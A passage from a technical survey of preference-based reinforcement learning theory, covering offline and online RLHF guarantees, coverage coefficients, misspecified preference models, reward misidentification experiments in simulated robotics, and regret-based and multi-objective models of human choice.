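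Zhan and colleagues also drop the assumption of known dynamics. They add a second confidence set, for the transition probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst case over both sets. The loss bound gains a term of order H r_max/√n times a coverage coefficient for transitions. Coverage of single steps is enough to keep that coefficient finite, because the data show every transition separately, while the comparisons depend on rewards only through their sum over a trajectory.

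### When single steps are enough

Three years later, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a guarantee for trajectory comparisons that depends on C_st. This is compatible with the earlier result because the data come from different sources. A robot that produces the junction data has to remember its last turn, because after an alley it always takes the street. Ren and Xie assume that the policy behind the recordings chooses actions based only on the current state. If such a policy takes each option half the time, it must also produce runs with two streets and runs with two alleys, and comparing those reveals the reward. The designer could make the original data fit their assumption by including the last turn in the state, but then the data would contain no case of taking the street after a street, and C_st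 would be infinite.

The gain is large on long runs. Suppose the example has H junctions instead of two, with a coin flip at each, and the two rewards differ by +1 or −1 at every junction. The root-mean-square difference between the two returns is then √H over recorded runs, while the difference on the best run is H. The error on the best run is therefore only √H times the typical error in the data. For ten junctions, this factor is about 3.2, while √C_tr is 32. Ren and Xie use a more general bound, in which the square of the ratio between these two errors is at most H·C_st.

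The OPAC algorithm alternates between updating a critic and a policy. The critic jointly chooses a reward and a value function that fit the comparisons and are consistent with the recorded transitions, while making the current policy look as poor as possible relative to the recorded actions. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with higher values. After enough rounds, and if the function classes are rich enough, the loss is at most of order H²√(C_st/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model.

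Ren and Xie also prove that H² is unavoidable for a learner that receives a noisy score of each run's return instead of comparisons. Coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² when the learner sees every step's reward. Their hard case has deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from getting one label per run. For comparisons, the preference constants may increase the number of runs by much more than a factor of H. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but returns range from 0 to H, and at a fixed temperature the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of H shrinks exponentially as H grows.

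The result also depends on a run's reward being the sum of its step rewards. Suppose a door opens only after the right sequence of H left and right turns, and the recorded runs turn at random. Only one run in 2^H succeeds, and either of two failed runs is equally likely to be preferred, whatever the correct sequence is. Ren and Xie prove that when a run counts only if every step succeeds, a learner with scored runs may need on the order of 2^H of them, even though C_st is at most 2. With 20 steps, getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 runs. Zhan and colleagues' method allows such rewards, but C_tr is then also exponentially large, so their guarantee doesn't help.

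### Caution as a game

Zhan and colleagues' third step searches over policies and, for each policy, over a set of rewards that has no simple description. They acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the limit on the likelihood with a penalty. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) develops a related idea into APPO, an algorithm with both a guarantee and a workable implementation.

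APPO is a game between a policy and an adversary who controls the reward. Given a policy π, the adversary picks the r that minimizes

V_r(π) − V_r(μ) + λ E_data | gap_r − gap_r̂ |

where V_r is value under r, μ is the policy that recorded the data and gap_r is the difference in return that r predicts for a pair of recorded runs. The adversary wants π to look bad compared with μ, but pays for every disagreement with the maximum likelihood estimate r̂. The theorem needs λ to be larger than C_tr. Otherwise the adversary could profit by inventing differences on runs that the best policy often makes and the data rarely contain.

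Calculating V_r(π) normally requires running π, which an offline learner can't do. Kang and Oh avoid this by letting the adversary choose a value function f(s,a) instead of a reward. Any f implies a reward, equal to f(s,a) minus the average value of the next state under π. A standard identity then turns V_r(π) − V_r(μ) into an average, over recorded states, of f at the action π would take minus f at the recorded action. The policy update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηf(s,a)), with a small step size η, and rescales.

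APPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_tr²κ²H/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. Kang and Oh describe this as matching Zhan and colleagues' bound, although the earlier bound grows with C_tr rather than C_tr². APPO also needs a number of unlabelled runs proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for the intractable method. Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons and 16 times as many unlabelled runs.

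Kang and Oh tested a neural version on simulated robot-arm tasks. They used datasets on which random or constant rewards don't produce good policies, which avoids the problem Shin and colleagues found. The table gives success rates in percent with 500 labelled pairs of 25-step clips, averaged over five runs. "Reward model" means an ordinary offline algorithm trained on a learned reward without an adversary, and "true reward" means the same algorithm trained on the real reward function.

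| Task | True reward | Reward model | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88.3 | 10.1 | 53.5 |
| Press button behind wall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 64.3 |
| Turn dial | 75.4 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| Close box | 93.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.0 | 26.8 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 | 98.0 | 87.7 |
| Pull lever | 98.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 |

APPO averages 54% and the plain reward model 49%, but APPO does worse on five of the eight tasks, and far worse on sweeping. Most of its advantage comes from the two button tasks. Doubling the number of labels raises the averages only to 56% and 51%. The labels came from the true reward, with a tie whenever two returns differed by less than 12.5, so they didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model that the theory usually assumes. The neural version also replaces the average over next states with the single recorded next state.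 The experiments show that adversarial training is practical, but they don't test the theorem closely.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A learner that can act in the environment has to create its own coverage rather than depend on somebody else's, and every comparison takes human time. Reinforcement learning algorithms need a great many runs, so asking the evaluator about every one would take too long. Learning the whole reward in advance is no better, since collecting the runs it requires is as hard an exploration problem as the original.

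*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) puts an interface between the evaluator and an ordinary algorithm that needs numerical rewards. The interface first generates one run τ₀ with random actions, and it keeps a set of reward functions that fit the evaluator's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a run τ, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same gap between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that gap without asking the evaluator. If they don't, it has the evaluator compare τ with τ₀ many times, applies the inverse of σ to τ's share of wins to estimate the gap, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

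Each question removes some disagreement, so only a limited number of runs need questions. The limit depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of runs in which no run's score can be accurately predicted from the scores of the runs before it. For rewards linear in d features, it is about d, because the scores of d runs with linearly independent feature vectors determine the scores of all the others.

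Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm behind the interface needs no more runs than it would with true rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of questions is at most about D²/(γ²ε₀²), where D is the eluder dimension and ε₀ is the tolerable error. This number doesn't grow with the number of runs, but it can still be large. In their example with finitely many states and actions, where the evaluator compares single steps, the bounds are H³|S||A|/ε² runs and H²|S|²|A|²/(γ²ε²) questions. Since γ is at most 1/4, the bound on questions is larger unless H exceeds 16|S||A|.

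The interface also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent. A person who has just compared two runs will probably give the same answer again, so a designer would need a different evaluator each time. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, an evaluator who ranks K/2 copies of one run and K/2 copies of another provides K/2 independent comparisons at once. They say a person is unlikely to behave this way.

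Chen, Zhong and colleagues had already extended online learning to general function classes in 2022. Their algorithm adds an exploration bonus and has a regret bound for comparisons of two or more trajectories. It can also handle preferences that don't come from any reward. In that case, it searches for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithm is computationally inefficient in general, even when there are few states.

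### Why a small share of human answers can suffice

Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, set out to explain why so few questions were enough. They analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps and are the usual choice for training chatbots. Their algorithm, PG-RLHF, runs in N phases:

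1. Run the current policy and record which features it visits, adding them to those from earlier phases.
2. Collect M comparisons. One run in each pair starts from a state and action that earlier policies reached and then follows one of those policies. The other comes from a fixed baseline policy.
3. Fit the reward parameter by maximum likelihood.
4. Update the policy T times on the estimated reward, plus a large bonus for actions whose features are still poorly covered.

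The bonus leads the next policy to visit unfamiliar states, so the comparisons in the next phase include trajectories through those states. The algorithm outputs one policy chosen at random from the policies from all phases.

To bound the effect of reward errors, Du and colleagues need to know how well the comparisons cover the runs that a new policy makes. The standard tool is the elliptical potential lemma. If a learner keeps adding feature vectors to a covariance matrix, a vector in a poorly covered direction improves coverage of that direction, so the vectors can't keep being surprising. Dueling RL relied on the same effect. In ordinary reinforcement learning the vectors belong to single steps, but this fails for comparisons. Suppose the delivery robot's data contain only the feature difference (1, 1), and a new run has one step with features (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). The comparisons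 cover neither step, and a bound that adds up their uncertainties is infinite. Yet the whole run has features (1, 1), which the data cover well. Du and colleagues therefore keep each run in one piece and bound its error by

|Φ(τ)|_Σ⁻¹ · |θ̂ − θ*|_Σ

The likelihood bound controls the factor on the right. The lemma would control the factor on the left, on average over the phases, but the covariance Σ is built from the differences x = Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂), while the bound involves Φ(τ₁) alone.

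The baseline assumption closes this gap. For every policy and every direction v, it requires

E[(v·x)²] ≥ c · E[(v·Φ(τ₂))²]

where τ₂ is a baseline run and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In other words, whatever the baseline's features contain must also show up in the differences. A baseline that always produces the same run violates this, because comparing it with itself gives x = 0. So does any baseline if all runs have the same length and the features count visits, since the total count then cancels from every difference. Du and colleagues avoid the second problem because their runs stop at random, with the same probability at each step. In an application, somebody would still have to find a suitable baseline.

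In the resulting bound on the loss, the term for errors in the reward shrinks like M^(−1/4), where M is the number of comparisons per phase. Another term shrinks at the same rate in the number of simulated runs per policy update, so Du and colleagues set the two numbers about equal. Each phase then uses M comparisons once but about M simulated runs for each of T updates, and human answers make up roughly 1/T of the total.

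They tested this on a small maze-like task with 22 states and five actions, using 30 phases with M = 2,500. Averaged over 50 trials, PG-RLHF did about as well as an algorithm that received the true rewards. By their formula for the number of runs, comparisons come to about 1% of all runs for T = 50 and 0.25% for T = 200. The share falls only because the number of simulated runs rises. The number of comparisons stays at 75,000, to learn 110 reward weights, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons. The argument therefore explains why human answers can be a small fraction of the data when simulated runs are easy to generate, but not how as few as 700 answers can be enough.

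Du and colleagues extend the result to two-layer neural networks. One error term in their bound shrinks only as m^(−1/16), where m is the network's width, so halving that term requires a network 65,536 times as wide.

### Starting from old comparisons

Many developers have old comparisons and can also collect new ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a posterior-sampling method for this case. The method's rounds work like those of Dueling Posterior Sampling, but it starts from a distribution that reflects the old data. It also aims for a good final policy instead of low losses during learning.

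With a logistic link, the posterior over rewards is harder to sample from than a Gaussian. The practical version randomly perturbs the data and the prior, then finds the parameters that best fit the perturbed problem. Repeating this with fresh perturbations gives approximate posterior samples. The fitting objective also extends to old data from several evaluators of different competence, so careless answers can count for less. The bound on the final policy's expected loss applies to exact sampling and is averaged over environments drawn from the prior.

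### The exponential constant

The guarantees of Zhan, Kang, Wang and Du all contain κ or an equivalent, which grows exponentially with the largest possible gap in return. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons is proportional to κ², which is about 22,600 when r_max = 5.

Some of this comes from loose analysis, as Lee, Yi and Oh argued. When the evaluator chooses one run with probability p, the variance of the label is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the logistic curve, so the noise falls as the curve flattens. Estimating a single gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers if the gap is 0, 15,000 if it is 5 and 2.2 million if it is 10. These numbers grow like κ rather than κ², but they still grow exponentially with the gap, and no analysis can change that for lopsided pairs. With a gap of 10, the evaluator picks the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons,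 and until that happens the learner can hardly tell the gap from one of 20.

Measuring success by win rate rather than return avoids the constant κ. Zhan and colleagues' proof first bounds the error in predicted choice probabilities, and κ enters only when they convert those probabilities into returns. Suppose the learner wants a policy whose runs win as often as possible against the recorded ones, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case win rate. The same argument then shows that its win rate is within about √(C_tr log(𝒩/δ)/n) of the target policy's, however large the returns are.

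The drawback is that win rates saturate. If recorded runs have a return of 0, a policy with a return of 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with a return of 10 wins 99.995%, so a learner could settle for half the achievable return and lose less than one percentage point in win rate. An algorithm that collects new comparisons can avoid this by changing the opponent. Against runs with a return of 5, the better policy still wins 99.3% of the time, but the other wins only half. If the learner keeps replacing the opponent with its best policy so far, the comparisons that matter stay near the steep part of the curve. Wang and colleagues' interface instead compares everything with one random run, which good policies soon far outperform.

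Like Zhu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues also study evaluators who compare single actions by their long-term consequences. The constant then depends on how much one action can change the outcome, which is often much less than the difference between two whole runs. However, the evaluator has to foresee what optimal behaviour would achieve.

Wang and colleagues' interface also works with learning algorithms for some problems where the learner doesn't see the full state. The other methods in the table assume that the learner records the true states. All except Chen and colleagues' method assume that choices follow a known function of the difference in return.

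| Method | Setting | Reward class | Data | Guarantee | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Offline, dynamics known or estimated | Any bounded function of the trajectory | Recorded comparisons | Loss of order C_r κ/√n, plus a term for unknown dynamics | Trajectory coverage; true reward in the class |
| Ren and Xie | Offline, dynamics unknown | General, additive over steps | Comparisons of runs from one policy without memory | Loss of order H²√(C_st/n), times preference constants | Step coverage; rich enough value functions |
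| Kang and Oh | Offline, dynamics unknown | General, additive over steps | Comparisons and unlabelled runs | Loss ε with order 1/ε² comparisons and 1/ε⁴ unlabelled runs | Trajectory coverage; true reward and dynamics in their classes |
| Chen and colleagues | Online | General preference functions | Comparisons chosen by the learner | Regret bound | Enough computing power for a hard search |
| Wang and colleagues | Online | General, with small eluder dimension | Repeated comparisons with one fixed run | As many runs as with true rewards; order D²/(γ²ε₀²) questions | Independent repeated answers; an algorithm that tolerates reward errors |
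| Du and colleagues | Online | Linear, or a two-layer network | New comparisons with a baseline in each phase | Loss ε plus an approximation error, with polynomially many runs | Suitable baseline policy; known features |
| *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* | Offline, then online | Parametric | Old comparisons, then one new one per round | Bound on average final loss for exact sampling | Correct priors; exact planning |

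## When the preference model or the features are wrong, 2022 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some candidate reward reproduces the evaluator's choice probabilities exactly. If none does, the model is misspecified. The estimate still converges as comparisons accumulate, but it can converge to a reward under which the wrong policy scores highest. This can happen when evaluators differ in temperature, judge something other than the return, or see only part of the state, or when a feature is missing.

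### Where the estimate settles

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the limit. Let p be the true probability that evaluators choose the first run in a given pair. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus

E_data [ p log( p / σ(θ·x) ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − σ(θ·x)) ) ]

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probability and the predicted one. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore converges to the θ whose predicted choices are closest, on average, to the real ones. The average runs over the pairs in the data, so a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much. Setting the derivative to zero gives

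E_data [ (p − σ(θ·x)) x ] = 0

If the model is correct, every bracket is zero at θ*. If it is wrong, the errors on different pairs only have to cancel, and the θ at which they cancel depends on the mix of pairs. The bounds for a correctly specified model don't cover this case. A pessimistic learner's confidence set still shrinks as n grows, but around the limit of the estimate instead of θ*.

A good fit doesn't prove that the learner has found what the evaluator wants. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds automatically if the winner and loser of each pair come independently from two fixed sources. An item's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source. If a designer pairs each run of a good policy with a run of a bad one and always labels the first as the winner, the model can fit these labels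 perfectly, regardless of what the good policy is good at. When both policies act in the same environment, the dynamics cancel from the ratio, and the learned reward for a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the good policy's probability of taking that action to the bad policy's.

### Two temperatures in one dataset

Suppose half the evaluators choose between two trajectories according to σ(z), where z is the gap in return, and the other half are three times as sensitive to that gap and follow σ(3z). Each group fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learner pools their answers.

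At z = 1, the pooled probability of choosing the better run is (0.731 + 0.953)/2 = 0.842, which gives log-odds of 1.67. At z = 2, the pooled probability is 0.939 and the log-odds are 2.74, whereas a single temperature would require 3.34. The sensitive group almost always chooses the better run at z = 2, so nearly all the remaining errors come from the other group. The apparent scale falls from 2 towards 1 as the gap grows.

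If the data contain both gaps, the learner fits a compromise scale. With a single feature, this scale is 1.49 when the two gaps are equally common and 1.63 when 90% of the pairs have the smaller gap. A wrong scale alone wouldn't change which policy is best, but with two features, each weight can end up with its own scale. The delivery robot's true reward parameter is (1, −2), so a near-collision cancels out two blocks of progress. The table shows what the learner infers from three sets of comparisons, each with unlimited answers.

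| Feature differences shown | Gaps in return | Estimate | Cost of a near-collision, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, −1) | 2 and 2 | (1.37, −2.74) | 2.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1 and 2 | (1.67, −2.74) | 1.64 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −2) | 1 and 4 | (1.67, −2.35) | 1.41 |

Suppose one route gives the robot nine more blocks of progress than another but five more near-collisions. Its true advantage is 9 − 10 = −1, but under the second estimate it is about +1.4, so the robot takes the worse route. Testing the model on more pairs of the same two kinds would not reveal the error, because it predicts both perfectly. A pair with x = (2, 0) would reveal it, but the gap is small. The model predicts that 96.6% of evaluators prefer the first run, and 93.9% do. If each answer is labeled with the person who gave it, the learner can fit a separate temperature for each person, which eliminates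 the problem.

The effect of a small error in the model of human behavior depends on the problem. For learning from demonstrations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in this model can cause a large error in the learned reward. If the human policy is log-concave, though, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. The experiments were more encouraging than the worst case, since better human models consistently gave better rewards.

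### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A missing feature can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose the robot's designer leaves near-collisions out of the features, and in every recorded pair the run with one more block of progress also has one more near-collision. That run's return is lower by 1, and progress is the only feature the learner can use to account for the difference. The learner therefore gives progress a weight of −1, which predicts every choice probability correctly but produces a robot that stays where it is.

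In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in neural reward functions. They used three simulated tasks with known rewards: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated runs of varying quality by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then labelled pairs of runs using the true reward, fitted a network to 52,326 comparisons, and trained a policy on the network's output for a million steps. The results below are averages over three random seeds.

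| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Policy training optimized the learned reward effectively. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the successful policy scored only 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin because fast joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the data. In the feeding task, most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth rather than its absolute value, so it rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

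The data were less varied than the number of comparisons makes them look, because 324 runs can form exactly that many pairs. The 1,770 test pairs came from 60 more runs. These runs resembled the training runs, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a policy that reaches states unlike those in the training runs.

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, so joint angles and velocities are irrelevant. Performance improved almost linearly as they removed these inputs. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, even with perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply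 only when the researchers added a feature indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

Hiding a relevant feature was worse than adding irrelevant ones. When the reward network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in 4.0% of runs. When the network had this information, the success rate was 97.3%. That is far above the 60.3% in the first experiment, so the set-up also matters a good deal. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs without information about the food. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the learner needed it to infer the correct reward.

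Noisy labels also led to worse policies while accuracy stayed high, and a correct preference model was not enough to prevent this. Labels from a noisy evaluator that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly still produced far worse policies than labels from an evaluator that never erred. In theory, Bradley–Terry errors carry information about the size of the reward gaps between trajectories, but with a limited set of runs and a flexible network, that information evidently didn't make up for the noise.

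A theorem in *RIME* (2024), a paper on noisy preferences, limits how much an error in the learned reward can distort the estimated value of a policy. If the reward is wrong by e on average over the states and actions the policy visits, its estimated long-run value is wrong by at most e divided by one minus the discount factor. A small error on the recorded runs is therefore not enough if a new policy goes elsewhere. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, the error was small on those runs and large wherever the new policy went. They also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the recorded distribution, using a second network to estimate how far it had gone. Performance got even worse, because the policy could exploit that network's errors too. The theory of penalized policies avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can calculate the penalty exactly.

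### Learning or inventing the missing features

One remedy is to keep the designer's features and let the learner add to them. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) did this in the driving simulator from Sadigh's work, where people with supposedly different tastes had ended up with nearly the same reward. The four hand-written features covered lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A small neural network computed a fifth from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The learner trained the network and the feature weights on the same Bradley–Terry likelihood.

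Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries chosen for them and another 75 that were the same for everyone. The learner used 70 of the first 100 for training and 30 to select the best networks, and its predictions were tested on the shared 75. The extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whom the hand-written features already predicted best. The best trajectories also began to differ between drivers, and all were safe except that driver's. These trajectories were the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates, and choosing them this way is a milder test of the reward than training a policy to exploit its errors.

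A learned feature can depend only on the network's inputs. The network's inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so it treated the two cases alike. When Katz and colleagues added an input for this, the network learned that one driver preferred to be in front. The queries also came from a learner that used only the hand-written features, so they weren't designed to show what those features missed.

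*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that starts with no features and no recorded runs. It is meant for problems such as setting pandemic rules, where trying out bad policies to collect comparisons would be dangerous or slow. In the first of its two stages, two instances of a large language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss a description of the task. This discussion produces a few measurable features, each written as a short program, with a guess at the range of each feature's total over a run.

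In the second stage, the learner makes up trajectories by drawing values of Φ(τ) at random from those ranges. An evaluator might compare a long, strict lockdown and few critical cases with looser rules and more cases. Each pair differs in at most two features, which should make it easier to judge, and the learner picks the pair it is most uncertain about. It then fits the weights in the usual way. Sadigh had let learners choose feature differences freely in a simulation to check the driving method, and here that procedure becomes the method itself. It solves the problem of covering the chosen features, but the results still depend on whether those features are the right ones and whether anyone can judge a trajectory that may be physically impossible.

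The researchers tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. In the most realistic test, a language model judged the comparisons after reading the kind of description of the goals that a careful person might write. For one insulin reward, EARS reached a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the whole reward function from the same description. For the other insulin reward, EARS reached 0.89, compared with 0.79. EARS did worse on one traffic reward, with a correlation near zero compared with 0.27.

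Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report good results with labels from the true reward, but these are harder to interpret. The true reward scores real transitions, so they first had to translate it into a function of the invented features, and they fitted that translation to the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation. No person has yet labelled comparisons for EARS, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on its rewards. Given Tien and colleagues' results, a good ranking of existing trajectories is weak evidence that a policy trained on the reward would behave well.

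### Judging decisions instead of returns

Even with perfect features, people may not choose by return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions depart from the best ones available. Let V*(s) be the expected return still to come from state s under the best policy, and let Q*(s,a) be the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. Then

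regret(τ) = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ]

and

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁) )

A clip of optimal actions has zero regret, and each suboptimal action adds to it. In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret equals V* at its first state, minus its return, minus V* at the state where it ends.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The first clip has a regret of −5 + 2 + 3 = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time. The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from the paper, one car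 speeds towards a wall that it hasn't yet hit, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second car's return, but most people would surely say it drove better.

The choice between the return and regret models matters mainly for fragments of runs. If two complete runs start in the same state and the environment isn't random, their regrets differ by exactly as much as their returns. In a random environment, the models also differ on complete runs, because buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high return but is still a bad decision.

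Ordinary reward learning can still work when people choose by regret. If transitions are deterministic, the negative regret of a step is r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward plus potential shaping with ψ = V*. A learner that assumes the usual model can fit such choices exactly if its reward class is flexible enough. It then recovers the shaped reward, which has the same optimal policies as the true reward as long as all runs have equal length. A reward that is linear in φ usually can't represent V*, so assuming the wrong preference model is more likely to harm the classical learner than one with a neural network.

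To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues built a 10 × 10 grid in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses elsewhere. They taught online workers these values as dollar amounts, let them drive the van, and then had each compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They fitted a temperature for each model and tested the model on held-out answers. The regret model predicted choices better than the return model, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to assigning a typical answer a probability of 0.57 under regret and 0.54 under return, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

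With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the return model. If anything, the comparison favored the return model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, its policy did worse than one that acted at random.

Fitting the regret model takes a lot of computation because V* depends on the reward being estimated, so every change to θ changes the best policy and the regret of every clip. Knox and colleagues avoid replanning after each change by calculating in advance the average future features of a fixed set of policies. For any θ, they approximate V* by the highest value among these policies. The difference in regret between two clips is no longer linear in θ, so the logistic regression and error bounds of the classical theory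 don't apply. The regret model also assumes that evaluators can recognize good decisions, which is doubtful when they don't understand the task well.

### Runs that cannot be ranked

In some pairs, neither run is better overall. If one is faster and the other safer, an evaluator may decline to choose, and learning methods have usually discarded such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat them as information about a conflict between objectives. Their evaluator can answer that the first run is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Their model has m objectives, each with its own reward parameter, so every run has m returns.

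The model gives each answer a score and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The score for "first is better" is half the sum of the m gaps in return, and the score for "second is better" is the negative of that. "Equivalent" has a constant score, α. The score for "incomparable" is β plus ω√m times the standard deviation of the gaps, so it grows as the gaps differ more across objectives. The parameter ω sets how sensitive the evaluator is to this conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

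In the delivery robot's pair with x = (1, 1), the first run is 1 better on progress and 2 worse on safety. If we treat progress and safety as separate objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and ω = 1, the evaluator calls the runs incomparable 68% of the time and prefers the first only 5% of the time. The ordinary model adds the two gaps to get −1, which doesn't show that the objectives conflict.

Drago and colleagues prove that, with the extra answer and two or more objectives, no reasonable model of the four answers has a loss that is convex in the gaps for every answer. By reasonable they mean that each answer is the most likely one in its own extreme case. "Incomparable" should be most likely when the first run is far ahead on progress and far behind on safety, or the reverse. Halfway between these two cases the runs are equal, and "equivalent" should be most likely. The natural loss for an "incomparable"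 label is therefore low at both ends and higher in the middle, and no convex function has that shape.

Gradient methods can therefore get stuck in a local optimum. If the learner finds the global optimum, the divergence between true and predicted answers shrinks like 1/√n. If it finds only a local one, the bound on this divergence gains a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, which more data doesn't remove. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that finds the global optimum in time polynomial in n when the number of features is fixed.

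Knowing the answer probabilities exactly determines the sum of the objectives, but not the separate objectives. With two objectives, it also determines each of them, except for which is which and how strong the conflict is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives give the same answer probabilities. The learner can always find the policies that are best for the sum, but may miss some of the other reasonable trade-offs. The evidence is theoretical apart from an illustration in a small grid world, and whether people use the four answers this way remains to be tested.

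### Is the right order enough?

A learner, however, needs only a reward that ranks the best behaviour highest, not exact choice probabilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes this case for language models. If a program generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same response. The paper assumes only that evaluators are more often right when the gap in true reward is larger. Bradley–Terry satisfies this assumption, and so do the pooled evaluators with two temperatures. Bradley–Terry is also a special case of the more general probabilistic reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026).

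As an alternative, Sun and colleagues split every pair and train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, they found this a workable substitute. However, the method relies on responses facing opponents of varied quality. If good responses mostly face good ones and bad responses mostly face bad ones, both groups win about half the time.

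Their theorem on recovering the order makes strong assumptions. With one choice of constants, it guarantees the right order for 86% of pairs if the learned order matches 99.9% of the labels and evaluators are right at least 99.5% of the time on almost every pair. The evaluators with two temperatures are right 84% of the time at a gap of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The argument also doesn't cover problems with random outcomes, where the order of the returns isn't always enough to choose a policy, as the earlier example of three ranked runs showed. Sun and colleagues limit their claim that order is enough to sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits, where one decision doesn't affect the next. The argument only partly covers language models trained with a divergence penalty, because the penalty makes the best policy depend on the sizes of the rewards.

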